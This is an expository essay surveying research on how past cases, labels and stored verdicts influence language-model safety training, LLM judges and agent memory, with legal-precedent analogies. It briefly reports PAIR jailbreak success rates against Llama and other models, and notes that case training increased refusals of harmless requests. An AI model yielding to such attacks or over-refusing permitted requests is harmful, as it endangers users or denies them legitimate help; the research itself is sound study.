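Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, use precedents to teach models which requests to refuse. They start from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They suspected that long lists of rules make a model rigid. For example, a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help a teacher who wants students to attack a practice website.

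In the first experiment, only the prompt changed. One version had detailed rules for twelve kinds of harm, and the other had brief general rules with a few example cases. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request to get past the first one's defences.

| Model | Attack | No safety prompt | Detailed rules | Brief rules and cases |
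|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | None | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | None | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought (8 billion parameters) | None | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Deepthought (8 billion parameters) | PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

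The version with cases beat the detailed rules in every row. But under attack, both versions left the Llama models much less safe than they were with no safety prompt. Only Deepthought, a model built to reason before answering, resisted the attack better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cases, because the prompt with cases had shorter rules and no version used the short rules alone.

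Jin and colleagues then trained two of the models on about 500 worked examples. PAIR succeeded against the smaller Llama model 38.0% of the time when the model was trained on reasoning from detailed rules, and 30.5% when it was trained on reasoning from cases. Against Deepthought, the rates were 79.9% and 78.6%, so the cases made almost no difference. Training on cases also made both models refuse more harmless requests. The share of XSTest's safe questions they answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought.

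The researchers finally recommend case-augmented deliberative alignment, which uses reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gets nothing for refusing without reasoning and gains a point for refusing with reasoning. PAIR's success rate fell to 20.4% on Llama and 76.2% on Deepthought, and the models answered 89.1% and 91.2% of the safe questions. But the researchers compared this method only with the untrained models and with other ways of training on cases, so the additional gains are evidence for reinforcement learning and not for using cases rather than rules.

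Despite the paper's title, these cases are illustrations rather than precedents in the legal sense. They show the model how to reason, but none requires a particular verdict. The reward checks that a refusal comes with some reasoning, but not whether that reasoning follows any case. After training, the model answers requests without being shown any cases.

### Changing outcomes and facts separately

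A past case could influence a model through its facts or through its recorded outcome, and earlier experiments don't separate the two. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied them independently. They asked language models to decide refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority. Of 310 requests, they kept 65 that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved on some attempts and denied on others. They instructed the model to apply the written criteria to the facts.

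One request comes from an Airbnb guest who wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request could go either way. The researchers wrote six near-copies of it with clearer answers. Three should fail, including one where the only fault is a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. The other three should succeed, such as a request from a guest who had no hot water at all in winter.

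DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in three of six attempts with no past cases in view, and in none when the three weak requests were in view and marked as denied. When the researchers changed only those three labels to "approve", it approved the request in all six attempts. In one of these, its stated reason, that an advertised amenity didn't work, came from the policy, so someone who read only that reason would have no cause to suspect that the labels had affected the decision.

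The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests, as a percentage. Without past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Facts of the three past cases | Marked "approve" | No labels | Marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| Call for denial | 76.7 | 58.5 | 32.1 |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raises approval by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second. The study uses the average, 39.1 points, as its main measure of how strongly labels influence decisions to match them.

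DeepSeek's approval rate was highest, at 76.7%, when requests appeared beside weak cases wrongly marked "approve", and lowest, at 6.4%, when they appeared beside strong cases wrongly marked "deny". When the labels were right, the rates were 40.0% and 32.1%. Three correct precedents for approval made the model less likely to approve a request than no precedents.

This pattern partly resembles the a fortiori constraint in legal precedent, although Yao and colleagues don't make the comparison. If a court had ordered a refund for a shower that sprays to one side, it would also have to order one for a guest whose hot water runs out, because that guest's claim is at least as strong. Similarly, if the court had ruled against a guest with no hot water at all, it would have to rule against the guest whose hot water runs out. Correct labels don't require either decision, because a claim can be stronger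 than one that failed and weaker than one that succeeded.

Still, the resemblance doesn't justify what the model did. Its instructions gave authority only to the written policy, so a wrong label on a past case should have made no difference. The constraint also can't explain why cases with no labels affected the results.

### Instructions, near-copies and searches

Telling the model to disregard past decisions helped only partly. The label effect in this part of the study was 39.0 points without such an instruction. An instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it to 29.1, and one saying that they might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced it to 21.8. Giving the model a reason to distrust the labels may work better than ordering it to ignore them, but two instructions are too few to establish this.

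Letting the model reason before answering had a similar result. On a separate set of requests under six fictional policies, the label effect was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without it.

When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, their labels had a much smaller effect of 6.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. How closely a case matched the request made a large difference, so DeepSeek was not simply copying whatever verdict it saw. This is better than indiscriminate copying, but a similarity search is designed to return close matches, whose labels had the most influence.

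Yao and colleagues tested this by putting 780 near-copies into a store and letting a keyword search choose three for each request. Flipping every label in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. When they removed a request's own near-copies, so that the search had to use cases written for other requests, the shift was still 15.6 points. So a mistaken label can affect decisions on other requests, and mistakes could accumulate if the system stores those decisions too.

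### Models that don't follow the labels

The researchers repeated the main experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, which changed only the facts relevant to the disputed criterion. In the table, the label effect is the change in approval when the labels change from "deny" to "approve". The facts effect is the change in approval when unlabelled cases that call for approval replace unlabelled cases that call for denial. Figures are in percentage points, with results for the first set of near-copies before the slash and results for the second after it.

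| Model | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

The smallest model in each family, Haiku and Luna, clearly followed the labels. The largest, Opus and Sol, showed no clear tendency to follow them, and Sol moved slightly away from the second set. This might mean stronger models are better at putting the written policy first, as their instructions required. But an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. With the second set, "approve" labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

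Even when the models ignored the labels, the past cases still influenced their judgments. All six approved less often when shown unlabelled cases that called for approval than when shown ones that called for denial. For Opus and Sol, the difference reached about 40 points.

### Why strong cases can count against weaker ones

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts effect. The model may use the past cases to identify what the new request lacks. In one attempt, DeepSeek's reason was that a guest with ten minutes of hot water had suffered only a minor inconvenience compared with guests who had no water at all. Alternatively, strong cases may raise the model's standard, so that an ordinary request seems inadequate beside them, which the researchers call contrast bias. In an earlier experiment that they cite, language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly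 relevant ones.

The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict fewer approvals beside stronger cases. One might expect sound inference to lower approval mainly for requests that ought to fail. The researchers checked this on requests that people had also judged. DeepSeek's facts effect was −25.0 points where people favoured denial and −24.6 where they favoured approval. This result is compatible with both explanations. The similar effects suggest a general bias, but they could also arise if the model detected a real difference and wrongly treated it as decisive.

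Neither would justify the change under the a fortiori constraint, since approving a stronger claim doesn't count against a weaker one. The cases also had no labels, so there was no decision.

Unlike the label effect, the facts effect remained clear with near-copies of a different request, at −16.7 points for DeepSeek. So removing the outcomes from a store of past cases would not make the cases harmless.

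### Correct precedents and human answers

Three people who had not seen the labels or the experimental conditions also judged 40 of the requests using only the written policies, and agreed on a clear answer for 39. Compared with having no past cases, DeepSeek's agreement with that answer rose by 20.5 points when all three labels beside a request matched it and fell by 18.6 points when all three contradicted it.

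The strongest models agreed less with people when shown past cases, even correctly labelled ones. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the human answer 94.9% of the time without past cases. Adding three correctly labelled cases from the keyword search lowered its agreement by 15.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 19.7. Flipping those labels to make them wrong raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. This rules out the simple explanation that Opus defers to precedent, because deferring to wrong labels would have lowered its agreement further.

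A model that disagrees with the human verdict isn't always wrong here, because the policy didn't directly decide the answer for 35 of the 40 requests, and the verdict on those is a consensus on a close call. Still, the results suggest that a model that can already apply a policy well may do worse when it is shown similar cases, even if those precedents are accurate.

The study has other limits. Yao and colleagues wrote the requests and near-copies themselves with an AI assistant, and they selected requests that were close calls for DeepSeek but may not be for the other models. Real stores contain messier records and fewer near-copies. The nine policies are also a small sample, and some effects that looked clear across requests were less certain when the researchers compared whole policies.

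The selection also matters for the painkiller example. If a model has learned that an adult dose can harm an infant, the infant question may not be borderline for it, and the study doesn't show that labels on adult cases would change the model's verdict.

### Earlier verdicts as anchors

A model's input may also include an earlier verdict on the text it is judging. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. Those who saw 10 estimated 25% and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

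Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight language models, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, each text came with a note describing it as a revision and giving an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 of a point, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

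In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, the average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 with the note, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This isn't quite anchoring in the usual sense, because the note seems to have made the model stricter without drawing it towards a particular number. On another text, however, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each point in the earlier one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number.

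Earlier labels had similar effects on real decisions. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 commercial messages that an older program had checked for prohibited content. On 222 messages that the program had got wrong, GPT-4.1 was right 21.6% of the time on its own and 11.3% of the time when given the wrong label. In a separate group, it judged 167 messages correctly on its own, but changed 17 of those answers to match a wrong label when given one.

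A warning to disregard earlier judgments removed the average loss of accuracy on the second group of messages, but it didn't reduce the fall in score on the one scored text where the researchers tried it. Telling the model to reason step by step increased that fall from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Together with DeepSeek's partial response to instructions, these results suggest that developers need to test such warnings on each task.

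Verdicts on other items are closer to precedents than an earlier verdict on the same text, which is more like a lower court's ruling on appeal. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether verdicts on other items influence a model that judges many items in one conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals, each asked either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in some conversations, 90% "no" in others, and evenly split in the rest.

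The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, although a few of those changes were probably due to chance. Five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty, and verdicts changed most on items where the model had been uncertain. The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit reports an overall shift towards "no", but in a closer test of two models on computer code, both kinds of one-sided history made "yes" more likely.

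The earlier items belonged to the same field as the later ones but were otherwise irrelevant, so a court would have no reason to consider them. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item. Chen and Zhang already do something similar by asking the model about each past case separately.

### Finding the differences that matter

These experiments measure whether past cases change a verdict, not whether a model can explain which differences between cases should change it. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests that ability directly with invented trade secrets disputes. Each question compares a new case with a precedent, and each case has four of CATO's factors. The models receive the factors already identified, along with CATO's hierarchy for the harder tasks.

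The researchers tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three tasks. The models were very accurate at listing the differences that could weaken the precedent. When they had to say whether one side could emphasise a given difference and whether the other could downplay it, accuracy ranged from 65% to 92%. When they had to apply both tests to every difference and list the significant ones, accuracy ranged from 11% to 34%.

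The last task is strict, because one missing or extra factor makes the whole answer wrong. But this doesn't fully explain the low scores. Two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight ways. If a model judges each difference correctly 92% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should judge all eight correctly with a probability of

$$0.92^8 \approx 0.51$$

The best score was well below this. The models probably had trouble keeping track of the whole comparison, even when they could assess its parts. They also wrote more reasoning on questions they got wrong, perhaps because those questions were harder.

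Newer models may do much better. A simple program can already solve these questions perfectly by applying the formal rules, so a language model would be more useful for reading the facts and detecting the factors, which this test leaves out.

*TriBench-Ko* starts from written facts instead of factors. Its hardest items used a list of precedents from which the researchers had left some out, and the average score on these was 0.29 out of 1. The models could write only very short answers, which kept some from reasoning at length as they normally would. Even so, the models were worse at noticing that a relevant case was missing than at spotting an irrelevant one, so a judge who relied on them for this check might miss a binding precedent.

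## How mistaken judgments spread, and how they are corrected

A judge who misses a binding precedent may decide one case wrongly. The harm grows if later judges follow that decision, and some mistakes persist even after a court corrects the original decision.

In a neighbour-based reward, a wrong outcome can spread to new cases close to it, giving them a wrong score or vote. If the program saves its own verdicts, the problem gets worse, because those verdicts become neighbours for later cases. Training adds a further problem by making overrated answers more common, as explained earlier.

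RewardFusion and MemReward are both open to copying and training errors. They avoid storage errors because RewardFusion searches a fixed set of training data, and the algorithm Luo and colleagues give for MemReward never stores a predicted reward as a new label. Storage errors matter for developers who want their collection of cases to grow as case law does.

### One early error in a small store

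Suppose a medicine's adult dose is safe only from the age of 16, and a program judges answers that recommend this dose to patients of different ages. For simplicity, the program compares cases by age alone. It gives each new answer the majority label among the three stored cases closest in age, then stores the result as another case. People labelled the first five cases. They correctly marked the answers for patients aged 8, 10 and 12 as bad and the answer for a 17-year-old as good, but wrongly marked the answer for a 15-year-old as good.

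Five new questions then arrive in the order shown.

| Patient's age | Three nearest cases | Verdict | Verdict if the program stored nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 good, 12 bad, 17 good | Good (wrong) | Good (wrong) |
| 13 | 14 good, 12 bad, 15 good | Good (wrong) | Bad |
| 13 | 13 good, 14 good, 12 bad | Good (wrong) | Bad |
| 12 | 12 bad, 13 good, 13 good | Good (wrong) | Bad |
| 11 | 10 bad, 12 bad, 12 good | Bad | Bad |

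Copying alone produces one new mistake, and storing the program's own verdicts raises the number to four. The verdict on the 12-year-old is the most worrying, because the store already had a correct human label for a patient of the same age. Two of the program's verdicts outvoted that label, and both resulted from the mistake about the 15-year-old.

The order in which the questions arrive also matters. If the same five arrive in reverse, starting with the 11-year-old, the program gets all of them right. By the time it reaches the 14-year-old, it has stored two correct verdicts on 13-year-olds, and these outvote the mistake.

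Suppose that, after the five verdicts in the table, a pharmacist notices the original error and changes the label for the 15-year-old to "bad". Someone then asks about another 15-year-old. The nearest case is the corrected one, but the second nearest is the 14-year-old, marked good, and every case that could be third nearest is also marked good. The program therefore approves the adult dose again, and it would do the same for another 13- or 14-year-old.

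If the pharmacist had made the same correction before the first new question arrived, it would have prevented all four mistakes. A later correction can still fix them if the program repeats the votes that followed the original error, in their original order. This only works if the developers recorded which labels came from votes and when.

### Training towards the error

Training changes which answers need judging. There is a standard formula for where reinforcement learning ends up if it fully maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the final probability is

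$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 5% of a system's answers to questions about infants recommend the adult dose, and the rest are safe. The safe answers score 0.3. The dangerous ones should score −1.0, but averaging with neighbouring cases about adults raises their score to 0.8, close to the result in the earlier RewardFusion example. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, training increases the share of dangerous answers from 5% to 28%. If the developers halve the penalty, the share reaches 74%. With the correct score and the original penalty, it would have fallen to about 0.03%.

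Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't undo this, because the habit is now in the system's parameters. The developers have to retrain the system. If they also store verdicts on its answers, the store fills with cases from the area where the reward is least reliable.

### Courts that copy one another

Courts face a version of the storage problem, because a later court may treat earlier decisions as evidence that those decisions were right. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that each have some private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law and can also see what other appeals courts decided in similar cases. As decisions accumulate, the courts rely more on one another and less on their own information. In the paper's real example, six federal appeals courts upheld a law's basic provision before the US Supreme Court found it unconstitutional.

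A simpler calculation shows that agreement among six courts may be no stronger evidence than agreement between two. Suppose each court's own reading of the law is right 70% of the time, and the first two courts agree. A third court should follow them even if it reads the law differently, because two readings outweigh one, and every later court should do the same. If all six courts read the law independently and agreed, the odds that they were right would be $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 161 to 1. If the last four only followed the first two, the odds are $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1.

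A court that understands this can discount the later decisions. Eyster and Rabin's *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* studies people who don't understand it. They assume that each person's choice reflects only that person's own information, so they count the earliest information many times over. They can become fully confident in a wrong conclusion, and on average they can be worse off than if they had observed no one. A neighbour vote makes the same mistake if it counts stored machine verdicts as separate evidence. In the example about ages, the four wrong verdicts added no information to the labels people had supplied at the start.

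Legal scholars use the term path dependence for the influence of earlier steps on where the law ends up. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway separates three strands of the theory: increasing returns (from economics), evolutionary (from biology) and sequencing (from rational choice theory). The example about ages is a case of sequencing, because the same questions in a different order led to different verdicts.

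*The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may make changed conditions harder to notice. Judges have less need to justify a decision when they see nothing new in the case. A similarity search has the same weakness because old and new questions about a drug still look alike after doctors lower its recommended dose.

### Why biased judges can improve the law

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, are more hopeful. In their model, courts decide when the owner of an unleashed dog is liable for a bite. Liability should depend on the dog's aggressiveness, $a$, and how crowded the place is, $d$. Both range from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely, and the owner should be liable when $a + d \ge 1$.

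The first dispute raises only the dog's aggressiveness, $a$, so the first judge makes owners liable if $a$ is at least some threshold. Judges who favour owners set a higher threshold than judges who favour victims. With a threshold of one half, the rule gives the wrong result in 25% of cases.

A later judge has to keep this threshold but may distinguish cases by crowding. She can rule that the owner of a gentle dog is liable on a busy playground, and that the owner of a fierce dog is not liable in an empty forest. Write $A_1$ for the first judge's threshold and $A_2$ for the one the second judge would have chosen in the first judge's place. After the second ruling, the probability of a wrong result is

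$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[A_1^2 + (1-A_1)^2\big]\big[A_2^2 + (1-A_2)^2\big]$$

If both thresholds are one half, this is 12.5%, so the new distinction halves the number of mistakes. If the second judge cares only about protecting owners ($A_2 = 1$), the figure stays at 25%, but every mistake now favours owners. The second bracket is never greater than 1, so distinguishing never makes the law less accurate overall in this model.

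It can still make society worse off in a particular case, by replacing less harmful mistakes with more harmful ones. But Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that its average effect over all possible sequences of judges is beneficial if changing the law takes judges little effort. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. Reaching the best possible rule is much harder, because it requires every judge to be unbiased, changes to take little effort, and the two kinds of mistake to be equally harmful.

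Gennaioli and Shleifer's companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), is more pessimistic about overruling. In its model, judges can replace the threshold without considering any new fact. A judge does so when the existing threshold is far enough from the one she prefers to justify the effort. If judges disagree strongly, the law swings between rules that favour owners and rules that favour victims, and may never settle.

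### What more cases can and cannot add

The Cardozo theorem depends on assumptions that a neighbour-based reward mostly fails to meet. It assumes that judges dislike every mistake, including mistakes that help the side they favour, and that opposite biases are equally common, so they cancel on average. But a single reward model applies the same bias to every case. Most importantly, a judge who distinguishes a precedent brings a new relevant fact into the law, whereas a program that stores another verdict only adds a case, which it compares by the same measure as before.

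The dog example shows how much this costs. Suppose a store contains an unlimited number of perfectly judged dog bites, but its measure of similarity reflects only the dogs' aggressiveness. At aggressiveness $a$, the owner should be liable in a fraction $a$ of cases, and a vote among three neighbours finds the owner liable with probability $q = 3a^2 - 2a^3$. The average error is

$$\int_0^1 \big(a + q - 2aq\big)\, da = 0.30$$

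The vote is wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than the first judge's simple threshold, and further cases will not help.

If the embedding does reflect crowding, adding correctly judged cases lets the vote follow the true boundary more closely, perhaps better than a judge's two or three thresholds. A growing store can therefore improve, but only through people's judgments of new cases, because the program's own verdicts add no new information. Training the embedding on pairs that differ in one important fact is closer to what a judge does when she distinguishes a case.

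### Agents that reuse their own experience

Many AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, keep records of past tasks and consult similar ones before starting a new task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports direct tests of record storage in three such agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices.

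All three started with a small store of records. The researchers then compared four policies for expanding it: adding nothing, adding every result, adding results that a language model approved, and adding results that matched the known right answer closely enough. The last policy stands in for careful human review. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
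|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they added everything than when they added nothing, though the difference was clear only for the first two agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output also closely resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong.

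Another run of the driving agent isolated the effect of errors by using the same retrieved cases with the true outputs in place of the stored ones. The original agent did worse than this error-free version from the start. The gap grew over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model chose what to store. With the strict policy, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the original agent was slightly ahead.

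The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact scores are out of date. But the researchers also found experience-following in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The strict policy's results are probably a best case, because real reviewers make mistakes.

Some agents store rules or summaries that a language model has written from their past attempts, and errors can also survive there, less obviously. If a rule is wrong, the agent acts on it, and the record of those actions may lead the model to write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Deleting the first rule leaves the records and the later rules in place, as with the pharmacist's correction.

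They break one round of the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the records behind a new rule were made with a faulty rule in view, $\alpha$ the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the probability that such a rule enters the store. The probability that all three happen is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

The same breakdown applies to the store of patients' ages. All five new cases had at least one wrong neighbour, so $q = 1$. Four of the five verdicts were wrong, so $\alpha = 0.8$, and the program stored everything, so $\eta = 1$. Developers can reduce $q$ by cleaning the store, $\alpha$ by improving the vote, and $\eta$ by checking verdicts before storing them.

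Wang and colleagues tested their remedy on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three language models. Their agent keeps the raw records, writes new guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, it succeeded 59.9% of the time. Agents that kept only raw records succeeded 53.5% of the time, those that kept only rules 49.0%, and those that kept both 49.3%.

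A closer comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance. On the household tasks, storing it lowered one model's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% and another's from 96.0% to 92.7%. The evidence that errors caused the decline is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty ones, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Reused experience can do harm even without errors in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Task Experiential Learning on LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, store each step of an agent's work with a reward. When choosing a step to reuse, they give equal weight to its similarity and its reward. Whole past solutions raised the score on a set of programming problems from 76.7% to 90.0%, but lowered it on school mathematics from 70.0% to 60.0%. The researchers suggest that the mathematics problems had too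 little in common for old solutions to help, so these only distracted the agent. (The scores look like results on about 30 problems, so the drop may amount to three of them.)

Their retrieval formula would also favour overrated cases. A stored step with a similarity of 0.90 and a reward of 1.0 gets a retrieval score of 0.95. A closer match, with a similarity of 0.98 and a reward of 0.5, gets only 0.74. If the reward of 1.0 is too high, that mistake makes the step more likely to be reused.

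These agents perform tasks, whereas a reward model judges outputs, and much less is known about judges with memory. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that keep earlier findings and selected examples of past evaluations. It compares five judges that gather evidence before deciding and finds that their advantage over ordinary judges is uneven. The flipped-label experiment described earlier showed that wrong stored labels can change a model's verdicts, but the researchers did not feed the new verdicts back into the store.

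### Overruling a stored case

Relabelling a stored case is the closest equivalent to overruling a precedent, while deleting it removes its influence without putting a new decision in its place. Both are easy to do for a single case, but finding the later verdicts that depended on it is harder. Lawyers can trace which decisions followed an overruled precedent because judges cite the precedents they rely on. Developers can trace a program's verdicts this way only if they save the neighbours behind each one.

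A mistake takes more work to correct when more verdicts depend on it. Bell makes a similar point about courts in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, arguing that the scope for changing a legal approach depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. This is a reason to check the first cases in a store more carefully than later ones.

Gennaioli and Shleifer's results on overruling suggest that if two groups of labellers disagree about what makes a good answer, and each can change the other's labels, the reward may swing back and forth without improving. A label is worth changing if the new labeller has better information or has noticed a fact the first one missed, but disagreement alone is a poor reason to change it.

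Developers can also delete cases that have led to bad results, much as a precedent loses influence when later courts find that it works badly. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if an agent had used it several times and the resulting work was usually bad. When they measured quality against the right answers, deletion raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged quality instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor evaluator can cause good cases to be deleted, so the method needs a reliable one.

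### Editing by consensus

In 1972, Dennis Wilson proposed a method that takes less work and needs no outside evaluator. It compares each stored case with its nearest neighbours, often three, and deletes the case if most of them have a different label.

In the first five cases of the example about ages, the rule deletes the mistaken "good" label for the 15-year-old, because the three nearest cases are the 17-year-old (good), the 12-year-old (bad) and the 10-year-old (bad). But it also deletes the label for the 17-year-old, whose three nearest cases are the 15-year-old (good) and the same two younger children. That was the only correct approval, so every remaining label is "bad" and the program now rejects the adult dose for a 40-year-old.

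The rule does no better if developers wait until after the five verdicts in the table to apply it. By then, the wrong labels for ages 13, 14 and 15 match one another, so the rule keeps them. It deletes the correct human label for the 12-year-old because the neighbouring labels now differ from it.

Wilson's rule works well when errors are scattered and most cases have the same outcome as their neighbours. But it treats isolated mistakes and correct exceptions alike, and a common-law court creates such exceptions when it distinguishes a precedent. A court would not discard the decision about the innocent recipient who had borrowed against trust property just because most recipients had to return what they received. The closest legal equivalent is the influence of a long line of similar decisions, but a lone contrary decision stays on record, and a later court can still find it persuasive.

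A safer version would have a person check the cases that the rule would delete. In the example, the person would have to check two of the first five labels.

### Rank, appeal and review

Courts limit the damage from a mistaken decision partly through their hierarchy, since a lower court's ruling doesn't bind a higher one. Developers can copy this by giving some labels more weight. If a human label had counted three times as much as a stored machine verdict, the program would have made two mistakes in the example instead of four. The correct label for the 12-year-old would have outweighed the two wrong verdicts beside it.

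But the original mistake was also a human label, so it would also have counted three times. Giving senior labellers' judgments more weight spreads their mistakes further, and it can help only if the search retrieves the case the senior labeller judged. Developers must also decide who has authority over which questions. A pharmacist's label should count for more on a dose, but perhaps not on whether an explanation is easy to understand.

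In an appeal, another judge reviews the same case. Developers of a neighbour-based system could similarly send a case to a person whenever its neighbours disagree. In the example, two such reviews would have prevented all four mistakes, if the reviewer was right both times. The first vote was split, so the reviewer would have marked the answer for the 14-year-old as bad. The next vote would also have been split, and the reviewer would have confirmed its correct result. The last three votes would then have been unanimous and correct.

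Without early review, the disagreement between cases that would prompt a later review disappears. After the five verdicts in the table, the three cases nearest to a new one involving another 14-year-old are all marked good, so the program sends nothing to the reviewer. Daughety and Reinganum describe the same weakness in courts. When appeals courts agree, the supreme court rarely reviews their decisions, so a shared mistake may go uncorrected.

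Random checks can find mistakes in unanimous verdicts, though slowly. If 2% of these verdicts are wrong and people check one in fifty, they will find about one mistake for every 2,500 verdicts issued. They would do better to check more often in areas where an error could injure someone.

People who lose in court also have a reason to appeal. Some economists have argued that this improves the law, because bad rules cause more costly disputes and so come before judges more often. Gennaioli and Shleifer doubt this, because a litigant may also challenge a good rule before a sympathetic court. A reward model lacks even this imperfect check. The AI system doesn't contest a reward that is too high, and a user who later gets a dangerous answer never sees the score.

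Review takes time, so courts sometimes shorten it. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* models summary reversals, in which the US Supreme Court overturns a lower court's decision without a full rehearing. Quick checks of rewards could likewise cover more cases than full checks, but with a greater risk of replacing a correct reward with a wrong one.

### Recording reasons with outcomes

A judge who publishes her reasons makes her mistakes easier to find. If the person who approved the adult dose for the 15-year-old had written "the patient is over 12", the pharmacist could have seen at once that the age limit was wrong and searched for every other label with the same reason. From a label of "good" with no reason, the pharmacist can't tell whether the person chose it by accident, was judging the wording or was mistaken about the medicine, and each would need a different correction.

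Written reasons take longer to collect, and people may give reasons that did not determine their judgment. A written reason can also spread an error further than a label would. A wrong label affects only nearby cases, but a program that applied "over 12" as a rule would approve the adult dose for every patient from 13 to 15, including those whose questions looked nothing like the original.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents that kept rules usually did worse than agents that kept raw records, which is a further reason for caution. A language model had generalised those rules from many attempts. A person's reason for one decision is narrower, and the experiment didn't test whether storing it would help. Still, it would be prudent to keep the full facts of each case beside the reason, as law reports do, so that a later reader can reject the reason and still use the case.
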